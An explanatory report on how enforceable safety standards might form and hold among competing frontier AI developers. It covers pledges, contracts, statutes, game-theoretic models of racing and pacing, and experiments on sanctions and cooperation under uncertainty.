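# How binding safety standards form among competing AI developers, and why they last or fail

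## What a binding standard among AI developers is

A binding safety standard is a rule that someone other than the company can enforce by penalizing the company for breaking it. In artificial intelligence (AI), such a rule might require an outside inspection before a company releases a model, require tight security around the model during training, or limit how fast companies may make their models more capable. These standards are hard to establish and maintain mainly because the companies that would have to obey them are fierce competitors.

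Suppose five companies are about to train more powerful models, and each would wait three months for better safety tests if the other four waited too. A company that waits alone gives its rivals three months to win its customers and hire its researchers. It also makes the world hardly any safer, because the other four models still arrive on schedule. So all five go ahead. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios described the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. The term fits only if a company would still want to cheat once all the others complied, and the results of the formal models depend on whether it would.

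People inside the companies describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. When Amodei called for pacing in a September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Their agreement did not oblige them to do anything.

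Some safety measures avoid this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" that works partly through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy, but much less plausible for going slower. Amodei seems to accept this, since *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists admitting outside evaluators as a step that Anthropic takes alone, and limits on the rate of progress as a step that needs the whole industry.

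A binding standard can also be a bad one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A rule that the leading companies write for themselves could undermine all of these benefits, for instance by setting requirements that only those companies can afford.

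### The developers, and why it matters that they are few

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google, followed by Meta and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX). When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared limit on development in November, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as rivals that would have to agree to it.

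Agreement is easier in a small group because fewer pairs of companies have to trust or watch one another. Five companies form ten pairs, while twenty form 190. But each defection (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain on those who keep it) also does more damage in a small group. A factory code still covers nearly the whole clothing trade if one brand in two hundred ignores it, but when one of three leading AI developers races ahead, most of the protection is lost and the two that kept their word fall behind an equally skilled rival. A company in a small group therefore has a reason to stay in that one small firm among hundreds lacks, because it knows its own breach would probably end the agreement.

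Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, trail the five. The strongest are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first day a public proprietary model had matched each open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The browser maker Mozilla, an advocate of open models, put it at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

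These figures give a rough limit on what the five could achieve by themselves. If they all stopped improving their public models and Moonshot kept its present pace, their lead on Raschka's measure would last about three months. The real lead is probably longer, since companies keep stronger models private and running the largest open models takes hardware that few people own. Still, an agreement to slow down that left out the Chinese developers would not last long unless it were mild or they were brought in.

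### Three tests and a ladder

How binding a rule is depends on who can enforce it, what happens to a party that breaks it, and how easily a party can leave the agreement. When leaving is easy, penalties deter less, because a company can avoid even a heavy fine by withdrawing the day before it breaks the rule.

Enforcers also need to see what goes on inside a company. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could provide this visibility, and Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pacing. But access alone doesn't give evaluators the power to enforce a promise. In a separate exercise in 2026, Anthropic opened internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat, in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating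 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted that Amodei's call for a slowdown came while the assessment was under way. METR could publish its finding, with Anthropic's redactions, but had no power to slow development.

The table applies the three tests to five forms that a standard can take, in rough order of strength.

| Form | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | How a party leaves |
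|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | Only the company | Reputation with staff, customers and investors | It rewrites the policy |
| A joint pledge | Nobody, though the other signatories can complain | Reputation, and perhaps the others' compliance | It announces that it is out, or just stops |
| A contract with arbitration | Any other party to the contract | Damages, or an order to comply | It waits for the term to end |
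| A condition of membership | The membership body | Fines, suspension or expulsion | It resigns, and loses whatever membership brought |
| A statute | A regulator or prosecutor, sometimes a private plaintiff | Fines, a ban on release, in some laws prison | It moves out of the law's reach, or gets the law changed |

A company's own policy can set it back considerably. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). But nobody outside Anthropic could have demanded the delay, and nobody outside can object if it ends early. A safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities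 trigger which safeguards, has the same weakness as long as the developer alone decides whether it has complied.

Some policies are too vague for anyone to enforce, because even an honest observer could not identify a breach. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter defines neither the kind of project nor "close", and gives only a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a "typical" trigger.

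A conditional commitment is a promise to do something only if named rivals verifiably do it too. It goes a step beyond an ordinary policy and addresses a developer's fear of waiting while its rivals go ahead. It also requires someone to check, from the first day, whether those rivals have complied.

Joint pledges add little beyond pressure from the other signatories. Executives of all five developers and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the September 2026 White House accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that no court can enforce it.

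Rivals also have to agree on what to measure before they can pledge to respect a limit, and the leading developers do not yet agree. Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that this kind of measure misses much of what makes a model capable. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its pre-training score.

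*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives figures from Kaplan that show how a limit based on pre-training loss (the prediction error from which perplexity derives) can fail. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a general index of capability. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit anywhere between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan prefers a mixture of capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. That mixture would probably measure the danger better, but it would be harder to write into an agreement because each added measure gives the parties something more to dispute.

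A contract lets the other parties enforce the standard. The best-known safety example is the Bangladesh Accord of 2013, which let clothing brands and trade unions take disputes over factory safety to binding arbitration. A similar contract among AI developers would face an obstacle in antitrust law (the American name for competition law). Courts are very suspicious of agreements to restrict output, and they may see an agreement to pause development together as one.

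Membership rules work through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that writes rules for its members and may discipline them. The strength of these rules depends on what membership is worth. Expulsion from a trade club is embarrassing, but an American stockbroking firm generally cannot deal with the public unless it belongs to the industry's regulator, so expulsion would probably put it out of business. The difference comes from statutory backing, meaning a law that makes membership or compliance compulsory, or lets a public body enforce a private rule.

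A statute is the hardest kind of standard for a developer to leave. Amodei now argues that only law can secure wide compliance, and the legislation UA.News describes would let a regulator forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. But a statute can still demand little. If it only requires companies to publish a safety policy, they can write whatever policy they like, and a contract with an active arbitrator can be stricter.

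### How competitors arrive at a standard

A binding standard can form by three routes. In confrontation, people who want a standard impose costs on companies until the companies accept it, as striking cloakmakers in New York did in 1910. In negotiation, the parties agree on a common rule because each prefers it to having none. For example, 李 reported in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, citing the American news site The Information, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks about a joint standards body by mid-September 2026. In a state-backed settlement, a public authority gives legal force to terms the parties have worked out, as when a European government extends a wage agreement to every employer in a trade.

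Real cases often combine them. A strike usually ends in bargaining, and employers who have conceded a standard often want the state to impose it on competitors who have not. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement combined them from the start: staff of rival companies put pressure on an industry, some of their bosses signed, and the request went to a government. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for a pacing framework that developers would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The same text states that this framework would not replace government action.

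This report draws on labour standards because they are the longest record of competing firms being subject to common rules. A mill owner in the 1830s who alone shortened the working day paid more to produce each yard of cloth than the mill next door. The owner might have welcomed a shorter day for every mill in the county but resisted one that applied only to their own. Trade unions and legislatures have worked on this problem for about two centuries, through factory laws and multi-employer agreements (one labour contract that covers several competing employers). Some of these efforts succeeded for long periods, and others collapsed.

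The analogy with labour standards is weak on how breaches are detected. Workers know when their wages are late or the fire door is locked, and they can stop production by striking. But when an AI developer skips a safety test, the people at risk are mostly outside the company and may never find out. Labour history is therefore more useful for understanding what makes competitors keep a rule once breaches can be detected than for working out how to detect them inside an AI company.

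### When a standard has lasted, and when it has gone

The evidence that a standard has lasted is stronger if companies kept it even when that meant losing a customer, delaying a launch or giving up a lead over a rival. Age alone proves little, since a rule that nobody has yet wanted to break can survive for years. Renewal is also evidence, because the parties could have walked away but signed again. Extension to newcomers is evidence too, and without it the standard covers a shrinking share of the industry. Amazon is one such newcomer in AI. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the strongest American open-weight model. No Amazon executive was among the six signatories of the White House accord, although the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting.

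A standard can be abandoned through repeal, which is public and has a date. It may also lose its effect while its wording stays the same, because exceptions grow or the activity moves outside its scope. Kaplan's objection to a limit on pre-training is partly a warning about this, since developers could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's delay has a small gap of this kind because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News's account of Amodei's notes. Companies may also simply ignore a standard that remains on paper if no one enforces it. Without inside access, it can be hard to tell an ignored rule from one that everyone obeys.

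A standard can continue after the agreement that created it ends, as long as companies still have to meet it and someone can still enforce it. For example, if a voluntary pledge lapses because a stricter law has replaced it, the standard is still in force.

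## What game theory predicts about joint safety standards

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can show which facts affect whether AI developers will keep a common safety standard, but it cannot predict whether they will.

Two developers are each about to train a new model. Each can either wait for better safety tests or rush. If both wait, they earn 6 each. If both rush, they earn 3 each, because they have spent heavily on hurrying and neither has gained a lead. If only one rushes, it takes most of the market and earns 9, while the other earns 1.

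| A's payoff | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6 | 1 |
| A is fast | 9 | 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by being careful. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B, which has the same payoffs, does too. Each gets 3, when both could have had 6 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios had in mind. A promise to be careful doesn't change the outcome, because A would gain by breaking it even if B kept its word.

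### Repetition, delay and fines

Developers train one model after another, so a breach today can hurt the developer that commits it later. Suppose two developers start out careful, and each will race forever once it sees the other race. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. How well it deters racing depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. δ can be low because a company is impatient or because there may not be a next round.

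Keeping the agreement pays 6 in every round, which is worth 6/(1−δ) in total. Breaking it pays 9 once and 3 in each later round, which is worth 9 + 3δ/(1−δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (9−6)/(9−3) = 0.5.

That calculation assumes that B responds in the next round. If A can race for k rounds before B responds, A collects 9 each time, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. With k = 4, δ must be at least about 0.84. The chance that the race ends for good also matters, because δ can't be higher than the probability that another round takes place. If there is a one-in-four chance each round that somebody pulls permanently ahead, δ is at most 0.75, and the agreement can survive if A can race undetected for two rounds, but not if it can do so for three.

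An outside enforcer can replace the threat of a future race. Suppose an inspector catches a racing developer with probability p and fines it F. Racing against a careful rival now earns 9 − pF on average, so being careful is at least as good when pF ≥ 3. If p is 0.3, the fine must be at least 10, which is more than the 9 the developer earns by racing. A company that couldn't pay such a fine, or expected to negotiate it down, would not be deterred much. Doubling the chance of detection to 0.6 halves the necessary fine to 5. Embedded evaluators could therefore help both by raising p and by shortening k.

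### When racing also endangers the racer

So far, the only downside of racing has been the rival's reaction. Now suppose racing can also cause an accident that hurts both companies, and each company's expected loss is 4 whenever one or both of them race.

| A's payoff, with accident loss | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6 | −3 |
| A is fast | 5 | −1 |

If B is careful, A now also prefers to be careful (6 against 5). If B races, A still prefers to race (−1 against −3), because it faces the danger anyway and might as well compete. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The outcome in which both are careful is now stable without fines or threats. A conditional commitment can be enough, because A has no reason to cheat once it has verified that B is careful.

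Being careful is the better choice for A, though, only if it believes there is at least a 2/3 chance that B will be careful. This threshold falls as the danger grows, to 1/4 when the expected loss is 9.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence about the payoffs, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would match their restraint.

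### Why it matters which game this is

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calculates the boundary between the two games. The post assigns 0 to a world where nobody builds superintelligent AI, a gain W to whoever builds it successfully, and a loss D to everyone if it goes catastrophically wrong. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building alone is worth (1−p)W − pD. When p is greater than W/(W+D), this is negative, so each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The boundary is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

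A commenter objected that an individual leader may assign W a much larger value, since building quickly could save that leader from dying of old age. The post's author conceded that the heads of AI companies might think this way. That would raise the boundary for the people who make the decision.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds. It argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest, partly because the advantages may be smaller than they look and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

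A less hopeful possibility is that developers are in a Deadlock, a game in which the players do better by racing together than by being careful together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points out that this is true of each round in one laboratory race, where each player receives a payoff of 2 if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe. Safety can be worth more only because risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so safety gives the higher expected payoff once the chance of disaster passes about 13%.

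The kind of standard developers need depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, they want an agreement but would cheat on it, so it needs penalties for as long as it lasts. In an assurance game, each developer will comply if it expects the others to, so the standard depends mainly on verification. In a deadlock game, developers don't want an agreement, so somebody else would have to impose one.

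A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game will end up with a pledge that developers break. But if developers are in an assurance game and everyone keeps telling them that rivals are bound to defect, they will believe it and race.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the worked example:

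- **Shared upside** raises the 6 that both get from being careful.
- **Shared downside** lowers the 3 that both get from racing.
- **Low exposure** raises the 1 that a careful developer gets when its rival races.
- **Low advantage** lowers the 9 that a lone racer gets.
- **High trust** raises q, the confidence that the rival will be careful.

Reducing the lone racer's payoff from 9 to 7, for instance, lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.25. Several of these numbers depend partly on developers' perceptions. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting developers who overestimate how much their interests conflict, which is much cheaper than building an inspectorate.

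### Rivalry, information and the number of racers

The worked example allows only two speeds, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. How much the teams mind losing is measured by a number called enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

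The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, when μ is 1. At this value, cutting safety completely is worth as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
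| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A race between AI developers is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is safest when the teams don't know where they stand. A leading team has more reason to cut its safety margin if it learns that a rival is close behind than if it doesn't know its position.

This is only a limited argument against inspection, because the teams in this model move only once and have no agreement to keep. The danger comes from knowing who is ahead, but enforcing an agreement requires knowing who is complying, so inspectors who reported only on compliance could support an agreement with less of the harm. The two kinds of information would be hard to separate if the agreement limited capability.

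Later models also find that more competitors usually increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Splitting that pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives each laboratory its own computing power. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

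### When rules help and when they do harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when regulation would help. In their model, teams that skip safety precautions work s times as fast as careful teams but lose everything with probability p. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams share it s times sooner, but lose it with probability p. Being careful is therefore better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s. Teams that copy one another become careful only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, a safety rule helps when p is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above that range teams are careful anyway, and below it the rule makes them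 poorer on average.

An assurance game does not guarantee that developers will become careful on their own. With these payoffs, the game is an assurance game from about 0.67 upwards, because a team facing a careful rival does best by being careful too. Yet up to 0.78, copying still leads everyone to be careless. In the worked example, a developer with no idea what its rival will do (q = 0.5) also races, because q is below the two-thirds needed for it to be careful. It would be careful only if the accident loss exceeded 5.

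A regulator rarely knows how likely risk-taking is to cause a disaster, so blanket penalties may punish harmless risk-taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models penalties that apply only to teams that promised to be safe. Two teams can agree to be careful, and the promise takes effect only if both accept. A team that breaks the promise is slowed down, either by its partner, at some loss to the partner, or by an outside institution. A team that never promised faces no penalty, but the most wary teams are careful only with partners that have promised. This arrangement gave good results in every short race modeled, including those where blanket penalties did harm.

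However, a disaster in that model destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk. Leaving refusers alone is much harder to defend if their accident would hit everyone. Welfare in the 2019 model is also the teams' average payoff, which excludes people outside the industry. A rule that makes developers poorer might still be worth having for them.

### Models of a slowdown

Two papers from 2026 deal directly with slowing down AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

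Whether pacing or constant racing can last depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for the danger of racing. Pacing cannot last if the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), and constant racing cannot last if it is above (1−g)α. Between these cutoffs, either can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

The low-risk case is a deadlock game, since the firms would earn more if both raced than if both kept a slower pace. The middle case resembles the assurance game. There is no straightforward prisoner's dilemma, because each firm immediately sees when its rival speeds up and can respond before the rival gains anything.

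When progress is hidden, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. If a new model stays secret for a time L before release, that lead is L(1−g). In part of the middle range, pacing holds only if L stays below a limit, much as the worked example required δ^k above 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that evaluators who track unreleased models would make pacing possible in more cases.

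In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops racing cannot restart, and its rival may learn of the stop late. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. They then add distrust by giving each firm's rival some chance of being irrational and never stopping. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow, but it also means a firm loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop.

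In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes slightly more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster. Below 0.56, stopping together becomes possible again. So when trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm, even though a large one helps.

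*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both assume only two firms and a fixed rate of safety progress. The second paper lists both assumptions among its limitations. The fixed rate probably matters more. If a slowdown moved researchers into safety work, safety would improve faster, which makes pacing easier to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But if good safety research requires studying the newest models, a slowdown might slow that research too.

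### Who has to join

With more than two developers, some can stay outside a joint safety standard and still enjoy its benefits. The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory of self-enforcing agreements to explain environmental treaties, where no world government can punish a country for leaving. Such an agreement lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simple model with five developers, being careful lowers a developer's own payoff by 5 and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the five, itself included. If all five are careful, each comes out 5 ahead, but a developer that is careful alone loses 3. An agreement among three gives each member 6 − 5 = 1. If one of them leaves, the other two would be worse off carrying on, so they stop, and the leaver gets 0. All three therefore stay. An agreement among all five is less stable. A developer that leaves gets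 8 from the efforts of the remaining four, which is more than the 5 it had as a member. A second developer then gains by leaving too, since it gets 6 instead of 3. The three that remain careful get 1 each, while the two outsiders get 6 each.

Suppose instead that a safety measure costs 1 and still gives everyone 2. All five would adopt it without any agreement, so they would all keep a pledge to adopt it, but the pledge would change nothing. Barrett finds that treaties tend to be either broad and shallow, with many members who promise little, or narrow and deep, with few members who promise a lot. Treaties are limited in this way because members can punish a defector only by doing less themselves. That hurts them too, so the threat is believable only up to a point.

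A minimum-participation clause is meant to solve this problem by keeping an agreement from taking effect until a certain number of parties, or certain named ones, have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, needed eleven ratifications from countries that made up two-thirds of world consumption. If the five developers sign a deal that requires all five, each has a reason to join because it knows that if it refuses, everyone will lose the whole benefit.

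A clause that requires all five developers to join is weak because the other four would still gain 3 each by going ahead without the one that refuses. If a developer expects the others to waive the clause, it stays out. A threshold of three avoids this problem because two developers really would give up if no third joined. Even that low threshold is useful, since no developer has to take on the burden of being careful before enough others have joined.

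An outsider can also change the game among the members. If a third developer races regardless of what A and B do, the accident loss of 4 always occurs. A and B then get 2 each if both are careful and −1 each if both race. If only one of them races, it gets 5 and its careful rival gets −3. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so the assurance game has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma, and the conditional commitment that worked for two companies is no longer enough. This assumes that the danger doesn't grow when A or B joins the race. If joining raises the expected loss by more than 3, being careful is still the better reply to a careful partner.

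In a scenario Gan models with three competing labs, a mild rule that binds all three reduces the risk of catastrophe more than drastic restraint by one. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when all three race, and 6% under the common rule that is best for the three jointly. If only one lab slows to the pace that rule sets, its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. A much milder rule that binds all three, and delays them by no more than 12 months, lowers the risk to 47%.

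Labs can also offset a standard's benefits by taking more risk in areas it doesn't cover. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But they respond by racing harder, so the risk falls only to 66%.

### The payoffs that nobody knows

These percentages describe a scenario, and the 75% is a judgement that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting value of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The incentive to race is also an input. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strongly the market would have to reward an early arrival to make them do so, so the exercise can't test whether the market really rewards it that strongly.

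Even the benefit of stopping is uncertain, because it depends on assumptions about the danger that game theory cannot test. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends when development ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an AI model whose capabilities have outpaced safety stays dangerous during a pause. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that growth, it would only prolong exposure to the danger.

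The predictions also depend on whose interests guide a firm's decisions. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. They note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. In real firms, the decisions are made by executives, investors and staff, who want different things and may disagree about the danger.

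That disagreement alone could make an agreement fail. Suppose A believes the accident loss is 4 and B believes it is zero. For B, the game is still the original prisoner's dilemma, so it races. A would be careful if B were, but it can predict that B will race, so it races as well. Evidence that persuades the most sceptical developer may therefore do more for a joint standard than further promises from developers who are already worried.

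## What experiments show about agreements between rivals

Game theorists have to assume how people respond to payoffs, but experimenters can set the payoffs, change one thing at a time and see what people do. Most of the experiments below used students playing for small sums, and none of those was about AI. One experiment deserves the most weight because it took place in working factories, with real enforcement.

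### Choosing to live under sanctions

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would accept sanctions they were free to avoid. Their 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, every player picked one of two institutions, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its common pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among everyone in that institution, including those who had put in nothing. Players then received 20 more tokens. In one institution, they could keep these tokens or spend them to change other players' earnings, with each token spent adding one or taking away three. Players in the other institution had to keep theirs.

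At first, 37% of players chose the institution with sanctions, and for the first few rounds those who chose it earned less than the others. By the last round, 93% chose it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4 out of a possible 52, while the few who still avoided sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the researchers' criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and in Oxford only 64% of players ended up in the group that allowed sanctions. The early reluctance seen in the original experiment was mostly absent, as more than half the players in every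 laboratory chose the group with sanctions in the first round.

Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, so a few willing enforcers were enough. But among five AI developers, a fifth is one company, and the other four may each hope that someone else will punish low contributors.

Sanctions also work more easily in the game than they would in an AI race, because the pool benefits only players in the same institution, so anyone who avoids the sanctions loses the benefits too. A developer that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits from the risk reduction achieved by those who join. The result therefore applies best to bodies that can reserve something valuable for their members, such as access to customers who insist on membership.

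### Voting for an enforcer that others can avoid

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested agreements that also benefited players who stayed out. The 164 participants, recruited at the University of Amsterdam, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each of the four players. In about half the groups, players first said whether they would join an organisation that forced its members to contribute everything. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to form the organisation, which a single no vote could block. If it formed, its members shared a running cost of 2 points.

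If three players join, each earns 23.3 points, compared with 20 when nobody contributes. The outsider, who contributes nothing, earns 44. If all four join, each earns 31.5. If players care only about their own earnings, an organisation of three should form, for the same reason that three out of five developers could sustain the agreement in the previous section.

Most players wouldn't form an organisation if one player stayed out. When only three of the four players volunteered, they went ahead 23% of the time. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. Despite these refusals, the option to form an organisation more than doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points to 10.6.

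Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that players cared about fairness and disliked supporting a free rider. This is plausible, but players also lost little by refusing to form an organisation of three. Without an organisation, they still contributed 4.2 points on average, which left each of them with about 22.5 points, slightly less than the 23.3 they would have earned as one of three members. A refusal may also have been a way to push the outsider into joining, because the same four people met again in the next round.

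A partial agreement among AI developers could fail to start even though every member would gain from it. Three developers may reject the minimum-participation clause set at three, which looked good in theory, if it lets two rivals race ahead at their expense.

In a second version, each point contributed returned 0.65 to every player, so even an organisation of two was profitable. Players approved 38% of the two-member organisations and 91% of those with all four players. Groups that failed to form an organisation contributed 8.5 points on average, while groups that never had the option contributed 12.4. This is weak statistical evidence that failed negotiations damage voluntary restraint, and the groups that failed to agree may simply have contained less cooperative people.

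### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Some disasters happen suddenly once a threshold is crossed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how uncertainty about such a disaster affects cooperation. Groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

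In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges, then contributed once, for real money.

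The threshold was 150 chips on average in every version, but the range of possible values differed.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
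| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

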